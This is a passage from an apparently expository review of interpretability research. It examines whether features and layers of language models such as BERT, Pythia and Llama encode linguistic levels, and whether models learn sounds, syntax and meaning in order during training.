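Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a number learned in training, and $\sigma$ sets most results to zero. Comparing $r$ with the model's input vocabulary shows which tokens tend to turn the feature on. Comparing $w$ with the output vocabulary shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. The two sets of tokens can be quite different. In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features matched input tokens and almost none matched output tokens, and the reverse was true in the last layers.

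Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and have similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. The exact shares mean little, because Liu and Deng set each cut-off so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass it. The definition is also quite different from what linguists mean by semantics. It accepts a feature that promotes words for "your" in several languages, but also one that promotes "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share only letters. The spelling test could also reject a feature that promotes "dog", "puppy" and "hound".

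Semantic features do affect the model's output. Liu and Deng switched off up to 100 of them per layer and measured how much the score changed for the token that each feature promoted most. They compared each feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same position and wrote with similar strength. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others, depending on the layer and model.

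Other features mainly direct attention. Some affect what a position attends to, and others make later positions attend to it. When Liu and Deng switched off features of the first kind, the median change in the attention pattern they had predicted was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for comparable features. The texts that activate such a feature may well share a theme, but readers couldn't tell from the theme that the feature directs attention.

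Their method covers only a feature's direct path to the output and to the next layer's attention, so a feature that fails both tests may still have effects later in the network. Describing only a feature's effects can also mislead. One feature in Pythia promoted plural verbs when researchers turned it up, but normally tracked a different noun. A good account needs to cover both what activates a feature in ordinary text and what the feature then changes.

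### When a state represents something

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Yetman objects that the word then means little more than "a cause of the output". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three stricter criteria: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

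Harding tests for information with a probe. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. For example, if half of all sentences have a plural subject, the uncertainty about number is one bit. If a probe's average error on new sentences, measured in the same units, is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. This criterion excludes very little. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, yet nobody would say that the map represents the ink.

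To test for use, Harding would remove the information, leaving everything else intact, and see whether the output gets worse. In "The man with the children … at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". If researchers erase the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural and the preference disappears, they might conclude that BERT had used that information. They would be wrong if the erasure had instead damaged BERT's analysis of the sentence's structure. Acevedo and colleagues did not change the model's activations while it was writing, so their results show that the vectors carry information about syntax and meaning, but not that the model uses it.

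The most disputed criterion is that a representation can be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that someone explains the mistake by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a noun as a verb. An experiment could test it by changing the activation only enough that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT's judgement improves.

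Correlation alone cannot easily account for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for false information. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* illustrates the problem for interpretability researchers with Santa Claus, whom people can think about although he has never caused anything. Harding's statistical notion avoids part of this problem, because a pattern of activations can be informative over many inputs and wrong about one. But if a "dog" feature is sometimes active for foxes at dusk, those activations may be errors, or the feature may correctly represent "dog, or fox at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It also affects the term "polysemantic", since a feature with two meanings can have the same activations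 as a feature with one meaning and some errors.

Yetman would drop the criterion of error and instead require that the information enable behaviour that holds up when conditions change, and that the state help cause that behaviour. A driver who holds a correct map upside down will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. These examples show that one can't infer a false representation from a wrong answer. But Harding's proposed experiment doesn't make that inference, because it corrects the state and checks whether the answer improves. If the state was already correct, the fault lies in how later layers use it.

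The "brain sciences" feature carries information, since the text usually concerns brains when it is active. Measuring its sensitivity can't show whether Claude uses this information. To find out, researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the model loses track of the subject while its grammar stays intact. The feature did not activate on the passage about axons, which is an error if it represents neuroscience but correct if it represents something narrower. Turning the feature on there would help to decide which. If the model's predictions improved, the inactivity was probably an error. If the model was already predicting words like "neurons" well, other features were handling the subject and the label was too broad. Until someone does such experiments, saying that the feature "activates on some passages about neuroscience" is as informative as saying that it "means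 neuroscience", and less likely to mislead.

The "rabbit" feature in Claude's rhyming poem has a better claim to a meaning, because interventions showed that features of this kind influence how the line ends. Its content is closer to an intention than to a report, so it fails when the line ends differently, not when the text contains no rabbits. The description "activates at the line break" would give no reason to expect that the interventions would also change the words leading up to the ending.

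## Do the layers of a network follow the order of linguistic levels?

A whole layer might specialise in one linguistic level even if few single features have a clear meaning. The order claim is that the lower layers of a language model deal with the form of words, the middle layers with syntax and the upper layers with semantics. Two studies of BERT that appeared at the same conference in 2019 made this claim popular. They used different tasks and measures, and later researchers have questioned both studies.

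### Ten tasks and twelve layers

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained probes on every layer of the 12-layer version of BERT. The probes received only the activation of the special token that BERT puts before every text. The ten tasks, divided into three groups, came from an existing test suite.

| What the probe has to tell | Group | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 12 |
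|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the sentence is | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words it contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| How deep its syntax tree is | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Which phrases are at the top of the tree | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
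| Whether the object is singular or plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Whether the verb is past or present | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Whether two joined clauses have changed places | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT's lower layers hold surface information, its middle layers syntactic information and its upper layers semantic information. The table fits their claim about the lower layers well, since both surface tasks peak early and the upper layers lose much of the surface information. For sentence length, the loss comes from training, because a BERT with random weights still scores 90.9 at layer 12, about 21 points more than the trained model.

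The other results fit the order less well. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. Only the task with the random noun or verb scores best at the top layer. Some peaks are also very flat. Tense scores stay between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12, so it hardly matters that layer 9 is the best.

The choice of which token to probe affects the layer at which the score peaks. The special token is the same for every text, so its activation contains no information about the sentence before the first layer. Any such information that a probe finds there later must have come through attention. This may be why the score for identifying which words the sentence contains is only 24.9 at layer 1, even though the model has just received those words.

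In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues described 3,000 phrases by the activations of their first and last words and had an algorithm sort them into ten clusters. The clusters matched the types of phrase, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. From layer 6 upwards, the score never exceeded 0.20. Phrase type and tree depth are both syntactic properties, but phrase type is clearest in layer 1 and tree depth in layer 6. The first word of a phrase often reveals its type, as "to" does in "to demonstrate", so the type may be readable from the activations after little processing.

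### Two ways to locate a task

The other study, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), compared BERT with older language software, in which one program labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out aspects of its meaning. In each of the study's eight tasks, a probe had to label one or two stretches of a sentence using their activations. For example, in one task it had to label "Pierre Vinken" as a person's name, and in another as the subject of "will join".

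Information about a task may be spread over several layers, so Tenney and colleagues did not simply look for the best one. For their first measure, they gave the probe a mixture of all layers:

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, x^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $x^0$ is the list of numbers that enters the first layer. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them during its training, together with the overall scale $\gamma$. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

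$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

If a probe gives half its weight to layer 2 and half to layer 6, the centre of gravity is 4, even though the probe does not use layer 4.

The second measure is the expected layer, which Someya and colleagues later used for the parts of a syntax tree. It requires a series of probes, where the first can use only $x^0$, the second can also use layer 1, and so on up to the top layer. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, with each layer weighted by how much adding it improves the probe.

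Tenney and colleagues reported that the tasks appear in a consistent order: parts of speech, parsing, the types of named entities (person, place, organisation), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The paper's abstract describes the steps of the pipeline as "interpretable and localizable" in the model.

But this order holds only on average, as they showed by following single sentences through the layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes had identified "toronto" as the target of the verb's action by layer 2 or 3. They still labelled it a place, and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, in layers 3 to 7. In the pipeline, the type of entity would come before the role.

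Another sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed to a proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed to an organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role of the one doing the blacking out appeared in the probes' predictions only in layers 6 to 9. This is roughly the expected order, but the part of speech was still changing when the entity type began to change. Tenney and colleagues infer that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions. A strict pipeline cannot do this, because its parser has to use the part-of-speech program's output unchanged.

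### A statistical test of both studies

Neither 2019 paper tested its order statistically, but *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested both. For the ten tasks in the table, it used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. τ is near 1 if tasks from a higher linguistic level regularly peak in a higher layer, and near 0 if level and layer are unrelated. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but fell to 0.269 when the two surface tasks were removed.

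The lower figure can be checked by hand. Three syntactic and five semantic tasks make 15 pairs. The semantic task peaks later in 8 pairs, earlier in 3 and in the same layer in 4. Niu and colleagues also tried assigning each task a different layer to maximize combined accuracy. The correlations were then 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them.

These results depend on which tasks count as semantic. One of the paper's reviewers asked why tense, subject number and object number were classed as semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed that these are arguably matters of syntax or morphology. Moving the three tasks to the syntactic group would strengthen the order claim, since the remaining semantic tasks peak later than the syntactic ones in 10 of 12 pairs and never earlier (τ of about 0.60). But it would leave only two semantic tasks, swapped clauses and replaced words, which is a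 weak basis for a claim about semantics.

For Tenney and colleagues' study, the two measures gave different answers. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with the order of the tasks in the pipeline (r = 0.319), and with eight tasks a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The expected layer correlated with it very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005). The order claim therefore rests on the expected layer, which has a property that is easy to miss. Here are three invented tasks in a network of four layers:

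| | Gain at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Task B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Task C | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0.0 |

Tasks A and B both improve most at layer 1, but B has a higher expected layer because its gains are more spread out. Its 4 points at layer 4 add 16 to the sum, while its 6 points at layer 1 add only 6. Niu and colleagues call the measure a "layer torque", since a small weight far from a lever's pivot can turn it as strongly as a large weight near the pivot. They also object that layer numbers only give an order. Nobody has shown that the step from layer 1 to 2 is as large as the step from layer 23 to 24, so multiplying by the layer number has no clear meaning.

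In Task C, where adding a layer makes the probe worse, the expected layer is 0, before the network has done anything. Niu and colleagues found that such drops were common and substantial in the BERT results, even though a probe with access to more layers should never do worse. Tenney and colleagues had suggested that a new layer can lead the probe to fit its training examples too closely. If so, the gains measure both what the layer contains and how well the probe generalises.

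To see how far spread alone could account for the order, Niu and colleagues used a measure that ignores where the gains fall. If $p_\ell$ is a layer's share of the total gain and there are $L$ layers, it is

$$K = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \ln(L\, p_\ell)$$

which is 0 when every layer contributes equally and grows as the gains become more concentrated. Task A has a $K$ of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and task B has $0.6 \ln 2.4 + 0.4 \ln 1.6 = 0.71$. In the BERT data, $K$ correlated with the pipeline almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.869). Spread also went with the difficulty of the task (r = −0.879), so one could describe the same ranking as running from easy to hard.

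All eight tasks had their largest gain in one of the first four of BERT's 24 layers, and six had it in the first layer. According to Niu and colleagues, a pipeline fits the data no better than parallel stripes of surface, syntactic and semantic information that run through all the layers, with the semantic stripe distributed more evenly.

The expected layer is still useful despite this criticism. Task B needs layer 4 to reach its full score, and task A does not. If the coreference probe keeps improving long after the part-of-speech probe has stopped, BERT finishes coreference later than part-of-speech tagging. But the claim in the title of the 2019 paper is stronger, because in a pipeline the later step also has to start later.

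### Layers that change with the sentence

Tenney and colleagues' probes learned one set of layer weights per task and applied it to every sentence. Niu and colleagues built a probe, GridLoc, that can weight the layers differently for each sentence. It first learns which tokens to attend to in each layer and then which layers to attend to. They ran it on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks with 20 random starting points and recorded the result after each of 30 rounds of training, giving 600 results per task. The correlation between linguistic level and layer was 0.503, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks.

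The preferred layer was also unstable. For tense, it varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers. For swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one random starting point and 0.8 with another, even though BERT and the sentences were the same.

The preferred tokens were much more stable, and they made linguistic sense. GridLoc attended to the verb or its ending to determine tense, and to the subject noun to determine the subject's number. The exception was tree depth, where the probe gave prepositions the most attention around layer 3, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. Nouns, verbs and prepositions all belong to the same step of the pipeline, so these differences between layers don't correspond to differences between linguistic levels.

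Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether attention weights show what matters in a network, so GridLoc's results need some caution too. The researchers conclude that BERT is organised linguistically, but that depth is not the best way to describe how.

### Distance between words

The distance between words could also produce the observed order, since coreferring words tend to be further apart than the words within a name or phrase.

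Jawahar and colleagues' data on agreement suggest that the distance between subject and verb matters. They hid the verb and trained a probe to tell from its position whether it should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, and the two were 1.5 words apart on average, the probe scored 90.9 at layer 1 and at most 95.7, at layer 8. With one such noun and an average distance of 5.2 words, it scored 40.4 at layer 1, which is worse than guessing, and 75.7 at layer 8. With four such nouns and an average distance of 13.3 words, the best layer scored only 48.9. The task was syntactic in every case, but the extra nouns and distance were enough to change what the lower layers could do.

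In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) examined how the expected layer varies with context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that the probe has to label. They reproduced the earlier findings using the 12-layer BERT and seven of Tenney and colleagues' tasks. For coreference, semantic roles, grammatical dependencies and relations between nouns, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer context lengths.

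A mixture of lengths can even reverse the order of two tasks. At every context length that Slobodkin and colleagues compared, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But if all the dependencies in a dataset are nine or more tokens long and all the names are three to five, dependencies come out higher. To see how this can happen, suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 2 when they are short and 5 when they are long, and names have 3 and 6. If half the dependencies are short and 90% of the names are, the averages are

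$$\text{dependencies: } 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5, \qquad \text{names: } 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 6 = 3.3$$

and the dependencies seem to come later, although they come earlier at either length.

Slobodkin and colleagues correct for this by giving both tasks the same mix of lengths. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, they compute

$$\sum_{c} \big(E(c, t_2) - E(c, t_1)\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

where $E(c, t)$ is the expected layer of task $t$ at context length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of the first task's examples that have this length. In the invented case, the result is $0.5 \times (3 - 2) + 0.5 \times (6 - 5) = 1$, so names come one layer later. In the real data, the correction made one difference between tasks more than 50 times as large and reduced another by 86%. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

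That number is less damaging than it may sound, because seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways and about 96% of those rankings never occurred, whatever the lengths. For named entities and dependencies, comparing equal lengths gives the order that the pipeline predicts, with parsing first. Distance explains part of the ranking, but the study doesn't show that it explains all of it. The study does rule out inferring the order of two tasks from their average expected layers alone.

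### Words that the probe has seen before

Some tasks are also easier to solve from memory. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) checks 17 datasets of the kind Tenney and colleagues used. It counts how many test items also occur in the training data with only one label. A probe can get these items right just by recognising the words.

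The share of such items varies greatly between tasks. The table below shows it beside a figure from Niu and colleagues, who ranked BERT's 24 layers by how much each improved the probe and compared this ranking with the layers' order. A high value for their figure means that lower layers tend to bring larger gains.

| Task | Test items open to memorising, % (Ray Choudhury and Kalra) | Tendency of gains to fall in lower layers, τ (Niu and colleagues) |
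|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98 | 0.659 |
| Types of phrase | 45 | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 38 | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 71 | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 32 | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 37 | 0.428 |
| Properties of roles, such as awareness | 5 | 0.370 |
| Relations between nouns | 3 | 0.261 |

Every value in the last column is positive, so even the most semantic tasks gain more from lower layers than from higher ones. Coreference, which should come late, has a slightly higher value than types of phrase. The tasks also rank similarly in the two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.76. One possible reason is that a probe can answer memorised items once it can identify the word, and the lowest layers are enough for that.

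This remains a conjecture, since Ray Choudhury and Kalra studied only the top layer of their models, not the order of layers. Even if it is correct, the order would not be just an accident of the datasets. Part-of-speech items are easy to memorise partly because the part of speech depends largely on the word itself, whereas coreference depends on the rest of the text. A linguist would expect that difference, but "properties that depend less on context become readable earlier" describes the order at least as well as "syntax before semantics" and applies to all eight tasks.

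Their results are encouraging for the content claim. They removed the items that a probe could answer by memorising and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. On the largest part-of-speech dataset, this lowered a linear probe's score from about 97% to 82% with the trained model and from about 62% to 17% with the random one. Much of the random network's apparent knowledge of grammar had therefore come from the probe's memorising. After filtering, the trained model was clearly ahead on most of the datasets, but not on a set of difficult pronouns, where the linear probe scored 48% with the trained model and 50% with the random one.

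### From BERT to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from one model trained on English. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) compared a Dutch version of BERT with a multilingual one on four tasks and found roughly the same pipeline in both. However, the most informative layers were consistently lower in the multilingual model, so a layer that works well for a task in one model may not work well for it in another. A closer look at parts of speech also raised doubts about whether the pipeline is neatly ordered.

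The widest comparison is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in six languages. The summer 2025 version dealt with word identity and inflection. An October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, reported that the order of linguistic levels persists in modern models. The version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics has the earlier main title again and covers only word identity and inflection, so it doesn't support the claim that modern models process syntax before semantics. Anyone who cites the study for that claim is relying on the October version.

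In the 2026 version, the probes classified each word by its dictionary form and its inflectional category. "Walked" shares its dictionary form with "walk" and its inflection with "jumped". Li and Subramani took the activation at each word, or at its last piece if the model had split it. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-type models. In Turkish, accuracy dropped from 95% to 25%. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 90% to 100% at every depth in English and was only a little lower in Turkish.

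They also used random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For inflection, the probes scored 40 to 60 percentage points higher on the real labels than on the random ones. For dictionary forms, there was almost no difference. This is expected, because a probe that recognises "walked" can learn to answer "walk" as easily as it can learn an arbitrary label. The early layers make it easy to identify each word, but this is not evidence that they group the forms of a word together as a linguist would.

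Inflection fits poorly into any sequence of levels. It belongs to morphology, and syntax depends on it for agreement, but information about it does not appear or disappear at a particular layer. This is possible because a model can retain information from its earlier layers. When Li and Subramani probed only the attention outputs, accuracy was lower than for the full activation at nearly every depth. In the middle layers, accuracy for dictionary forms was roughly 20% to 40%, compared with 60% to 90% for the full activation.

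They explain the contrast by suggesting that models keep inflection because it limits which forms can follow, and replace the identity of the current word with information that helps with prediction. But they point out that there are far more dictionary forms than inflectional categories, and that many of the errors involve rare words. The difficulty of the task could therefore account for part of the difference.

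Their interventions give another reason not to assume that a model handles a property in the layer where a probe detects it best. They took the average difference between the activations of, say, past-tense forms and "-ing" forms, added it to the activation of a word like "jumped", and checked whether a probe now classified it as an "-ing" form. This worked in most models. Steering was harder in the middle layers of some models, including GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where a few directions account for nearly all the variation. Probes were still highly accurate in those layers. The interventions measured only the probe's output, not the text that the model would have written.

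The fading of word identity agrees with Jawahar and colleagues' results on surface tasks, although one study used the word's own position and the other used the special token. The distinction between surface information and everything deeper is therefore the best-supported part of the order claim. It also depends least on linguistics, since image networks show a similar progression. The claim that semantics comes after syntax is more distinctly linguistic, but has only weak support. The best layers for the two overlap in BERT, and the high correlation for the expected layer could come from the spread of the gains, from distance or from memorised words.

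None of these studies tested whether later levels of analysis in BERT depend on earlier ones, as they would in a pipeline. If the parser in an old language program made a mistake, the programs after it worked with the wrong tree. One could look for the same effect in BERT by removing information about syntactic dependencies from an early layer and checking whether semantic roles become harder to read from later layers. Removing an equal amount of other information would show whether the damage was specific to syntax. The case of "toronto" suggests that at least one level depends only loosely on the one before it, since the probes' predictions of the word's role had settled while their predictions of its entity type were still wrong.

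## Do networks learn the levels in order during training?

A network might also learn the linguistic levels one after another, as children learn to tell speech sounds apart before they use sentences. To test this, researchers train the same kind of probe on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and see when the probe's score rises.

Comparing one level with another is harder, because each usually has its own kind of test. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) used the same method for speech sounds, word meaning and syntax in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*.

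### Three levels as tables of distances

They described each level as a table of distances. For English vowels, the distance is the number of articulatory features, taken from the PanPhon database, that two vowels do not share, from 0 to 12. For nouns, it is the number of steps between them in the WordNet hierarchy. In a simplified version of that hierarchy, "dog" and "primate" are two steps apart because both are directly under "mammal", while "dog" and "spider" are four steps apart. For syntax, it is the number of edges between two words in the dependency tree.

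Orhan and colleagues then fitted a structural probe for each table, the kind that Hewitt and Manning had used for syntax trees. They scored each probe by the rank correlation between its distances and those in the table, on new examples. The speech model was wav2vec 2.0, and the text models came from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. A speech synthesiser read the test sentences aloud, so both kinds of model received the same sentences.

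| Level | Speech model | Pythia 1.4B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.75 | – | – |
| Nouns | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Syntax | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The text models have no vowel scores because their input is tokens. An untrained speech model scored only 0.2 on vowels, so most of the 0.75 score comes from training. Models trained on French, music or environmental sounds scored much lower on English vowels than English models of the same size. The vowel result therefore depends on learning from speech, and largely on learning from English.

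### What the scores for meaning and syntax contain

The noun scores of the speech models need more caution. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are neighbours in WordNet, but they also sound alike, so a probe can place them close together without any information about animals. Orhan and colleagues checked this with speech models that had learned from other kinds of sound:

| Training data | 30M parameters | 94M | 315M |
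|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 0.044 | 0.065 | – |
| Music | 0.080 | 0.070 | – |
| French speech | – | – | 0.126 |
| English speech | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.147 |

A small model trained on music got as high a "semantic" score as one trained on English, and the French model came close to the English model of its size. Most of the score therefore reflects acoustic information. Some of it may reflect more than that, because the English model was better than a model trained on environmental sounds at sorting nouns into 167 of the 187 largest WordNet categories.

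Part of the syntax score also has a simple source, which is the distance between words in the sentence. Real text contains some sentences where this matches the distance in the syntax tree and others where it doesn't. In "The dogs barked", "the" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" depends on "barked", so the two distances are the same for every pair of words. A probe that used only which words were neighbours would score 1. The same probe would do badly on "The keys to the cabinet are old", where the two distances have a rank correlation of only 0.22 across the 21 pairs of words.

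The control models reached fairly high syntax scores, and their distances matched a chain of neighbouring words about as well as they matched the tree. The English models' distances matched the tree better. This is good evidence that the English models represent some syntax, but 0.76 overstates how much.

### The sequence in the speech model

Orhan and colleagues repeated the three measurements on checkpoints of the speech model. The vowel score rose first, then the noun score, then the syntax score, each after roughly ten times as much data as the one before.

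These intervals are only approximate. Orhan and colleagues also put the emergence of phonemes at about a billion words, counting repetitions, and the training run ended at around six billion. Two more tenfold increases would exceed that total, so the intervals must refer to earlier points on the curves. To compare the timing, they also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes the rise of the noun score to about 0.1 look as large as the rise of the vowel score to 0.75.

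Since the noun score is mostly acoustic, the middle step may have little to do with meaning. Orhan and colleagues therefore leave open whether word meaning or syntax comes first. They state in their abstract that speech and text models both follow a sequence of stages, but they compared the timing of the three levels only in the speech model. Their results show only that the geometry of vowels appears before the geometry of syntax trees in one kind of speech model.

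In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence with more levels. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and measured nine kinds of structure. Acoustic properties reached their best scores first, then a group of measures for sounds, syllables and words, and finally parts of speech and syntax. After about 10,000 training steps, most linguistic scores overtook those of a model trained on sounds other than speech, but parts of speech took about 25,000 steps and dependency trees about 50,000.

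Within the middle group, the order did not always follow the linguistic levels. Measures of word meaning sometimes peaked before measures of word form. De Heer Kloots and colleagues think timescale may explain most of the pattern, since a sound lasts a fraction of a second while a syntactic relation can extend across a sentence.

The sequence also depended on what the models had to predict. Wav2vec 2.0 and the first version of HuBERT had targets close to the acoustic signal. The second version of HuBERT had to predict categories derived from a middle layer of the first, which already grouped the audio into something like speech sounds. In that version, the levels developed more nearly in parallel, and the scores for sounds and syllables peaked before the acoustic score. The recordings were the same, so the language alone does not determine the order.

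### Different orders in text models

For text models, the answer depends heavily on how researchers define the levels. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared word forms with meaning in Pythia and OLMo 3. They tested word forms by checking whether a model gave "I love books." a higher probability than "I love book." In Pythia, such preferences began to develop by about 100 million tokens. To track meaning, they measured how similar each word's vector was to its final version, and this similarity began to rise only after a billion tokens. They conclude that models acquire morphology before semantics.

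But a word vector's similarity to its final version measures how close it is to settling, not whether it encodes meaning. If training rotated all the word vectors together, "dog" would stay just as close to "wolf", but both vectors would become less similar to their earlier versions. The study therefore shows that Pythia prefers correct word forms while its vectors are still changing, though it could already have learned much about meaning by then.

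*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found nearly the opposite order in another OLMo model. The study trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B to distinguish the two sentences in pairs like those below. The table shows when average accuracy across the layers first reached 70%, and how well a simple classifier did using only which words a sentence contained.

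| Difference within the pair | Training steps | Words alone |
|---|---|---|
| A moral word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 1,000 | 86% |
| Sentiment ("excellent" or "terrible" food) | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context (lying "to protect" or "to humiliate") | 5,000 | 63% |
| Syntax ("handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report") | 6,000 | 59% |

The easier it was to separate the sentences by their words alone (last column), the sooner the probe succeeded, so the order can be predicted without describing it as "semantics before syntax". Reblitz-Richardson points this out and doesn't rest the case for moral meaning in context on its timing. The better evidence is that a probe trained on three types of sentence could classify a fourth type with 85% accuracy in the finished model, compared with 60% for the classifier based on words alone. On that kind of test, moral meaning in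 context passed 70% by step 3,000 instead of 5,000, so even for a single property, the timing depends on the measure.

The training text also matters. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compared models trained on several kinds of language and found that knowledge of verb meaning was ahead of syntax early in training. With written text, syntax had largely caught up soon after the third pass through the data. Models trained on speech addressed to children kept the largest gap between verb meaning and syntax throughout training.

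The way a model divides its input into tokens can create or remove a stage of learning. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, gave small models pairs such as "sending" and "monding", and checked whether each model assigned the real word a higher probability. Some models read single characters and others read subwords, which are pieces of words. After training on the same text, the largest character model was right for 99% of common words and the largest subword model for 84%. The character models learned words first and syntax later, while the subword models improved on both at once. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that dividing the text in advance largely pre-empts word learning, since a model that receives "dog" as one unit doesn't have to learn that d, o and g belong together.

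The linguists' list of levels, from sounds through syntax to meaning, predicts none of this variation. If the noun score measures meaning, the list doesn't match the speech model's sequence either, because the model learned nouns before syntax. The claim about layers puts syntax before semantics, so someone who accepts both results would need to explain why a network learns the levels in one order and uses them in another.

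### A sudden change in BERT

Evidence that one stage depends on another would be stronger than evidence that it only comes later. The best-known attempt to find such evidence is *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). In a trained BERT, some parts of the attention mechanism concentrate on words that are syntactically linked, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times, and each time this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, as the model's prediction error fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model's score on BLiMP, a test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, also rose abruptly.

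To find out whether the attention was necessary, they changed the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $\gamma(i, j)$ is the strongest attention between two syntactically linked words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Prediction error | BLiMP |
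|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention during training, which tests its role in learning in a way that probing a finished model cannot. The penalty removed the sudden rise in grammatical ability, and they conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. "Necessary" is too strong for the average score, since the penalised model still reached 67% and guessing gives 50%. The penalty also affects more than syntax, because syntactically linked words are often neighbours. Penalising attention between words that are the same distances apart but not syntactically linked would show how much of the damage was specific to grammar.

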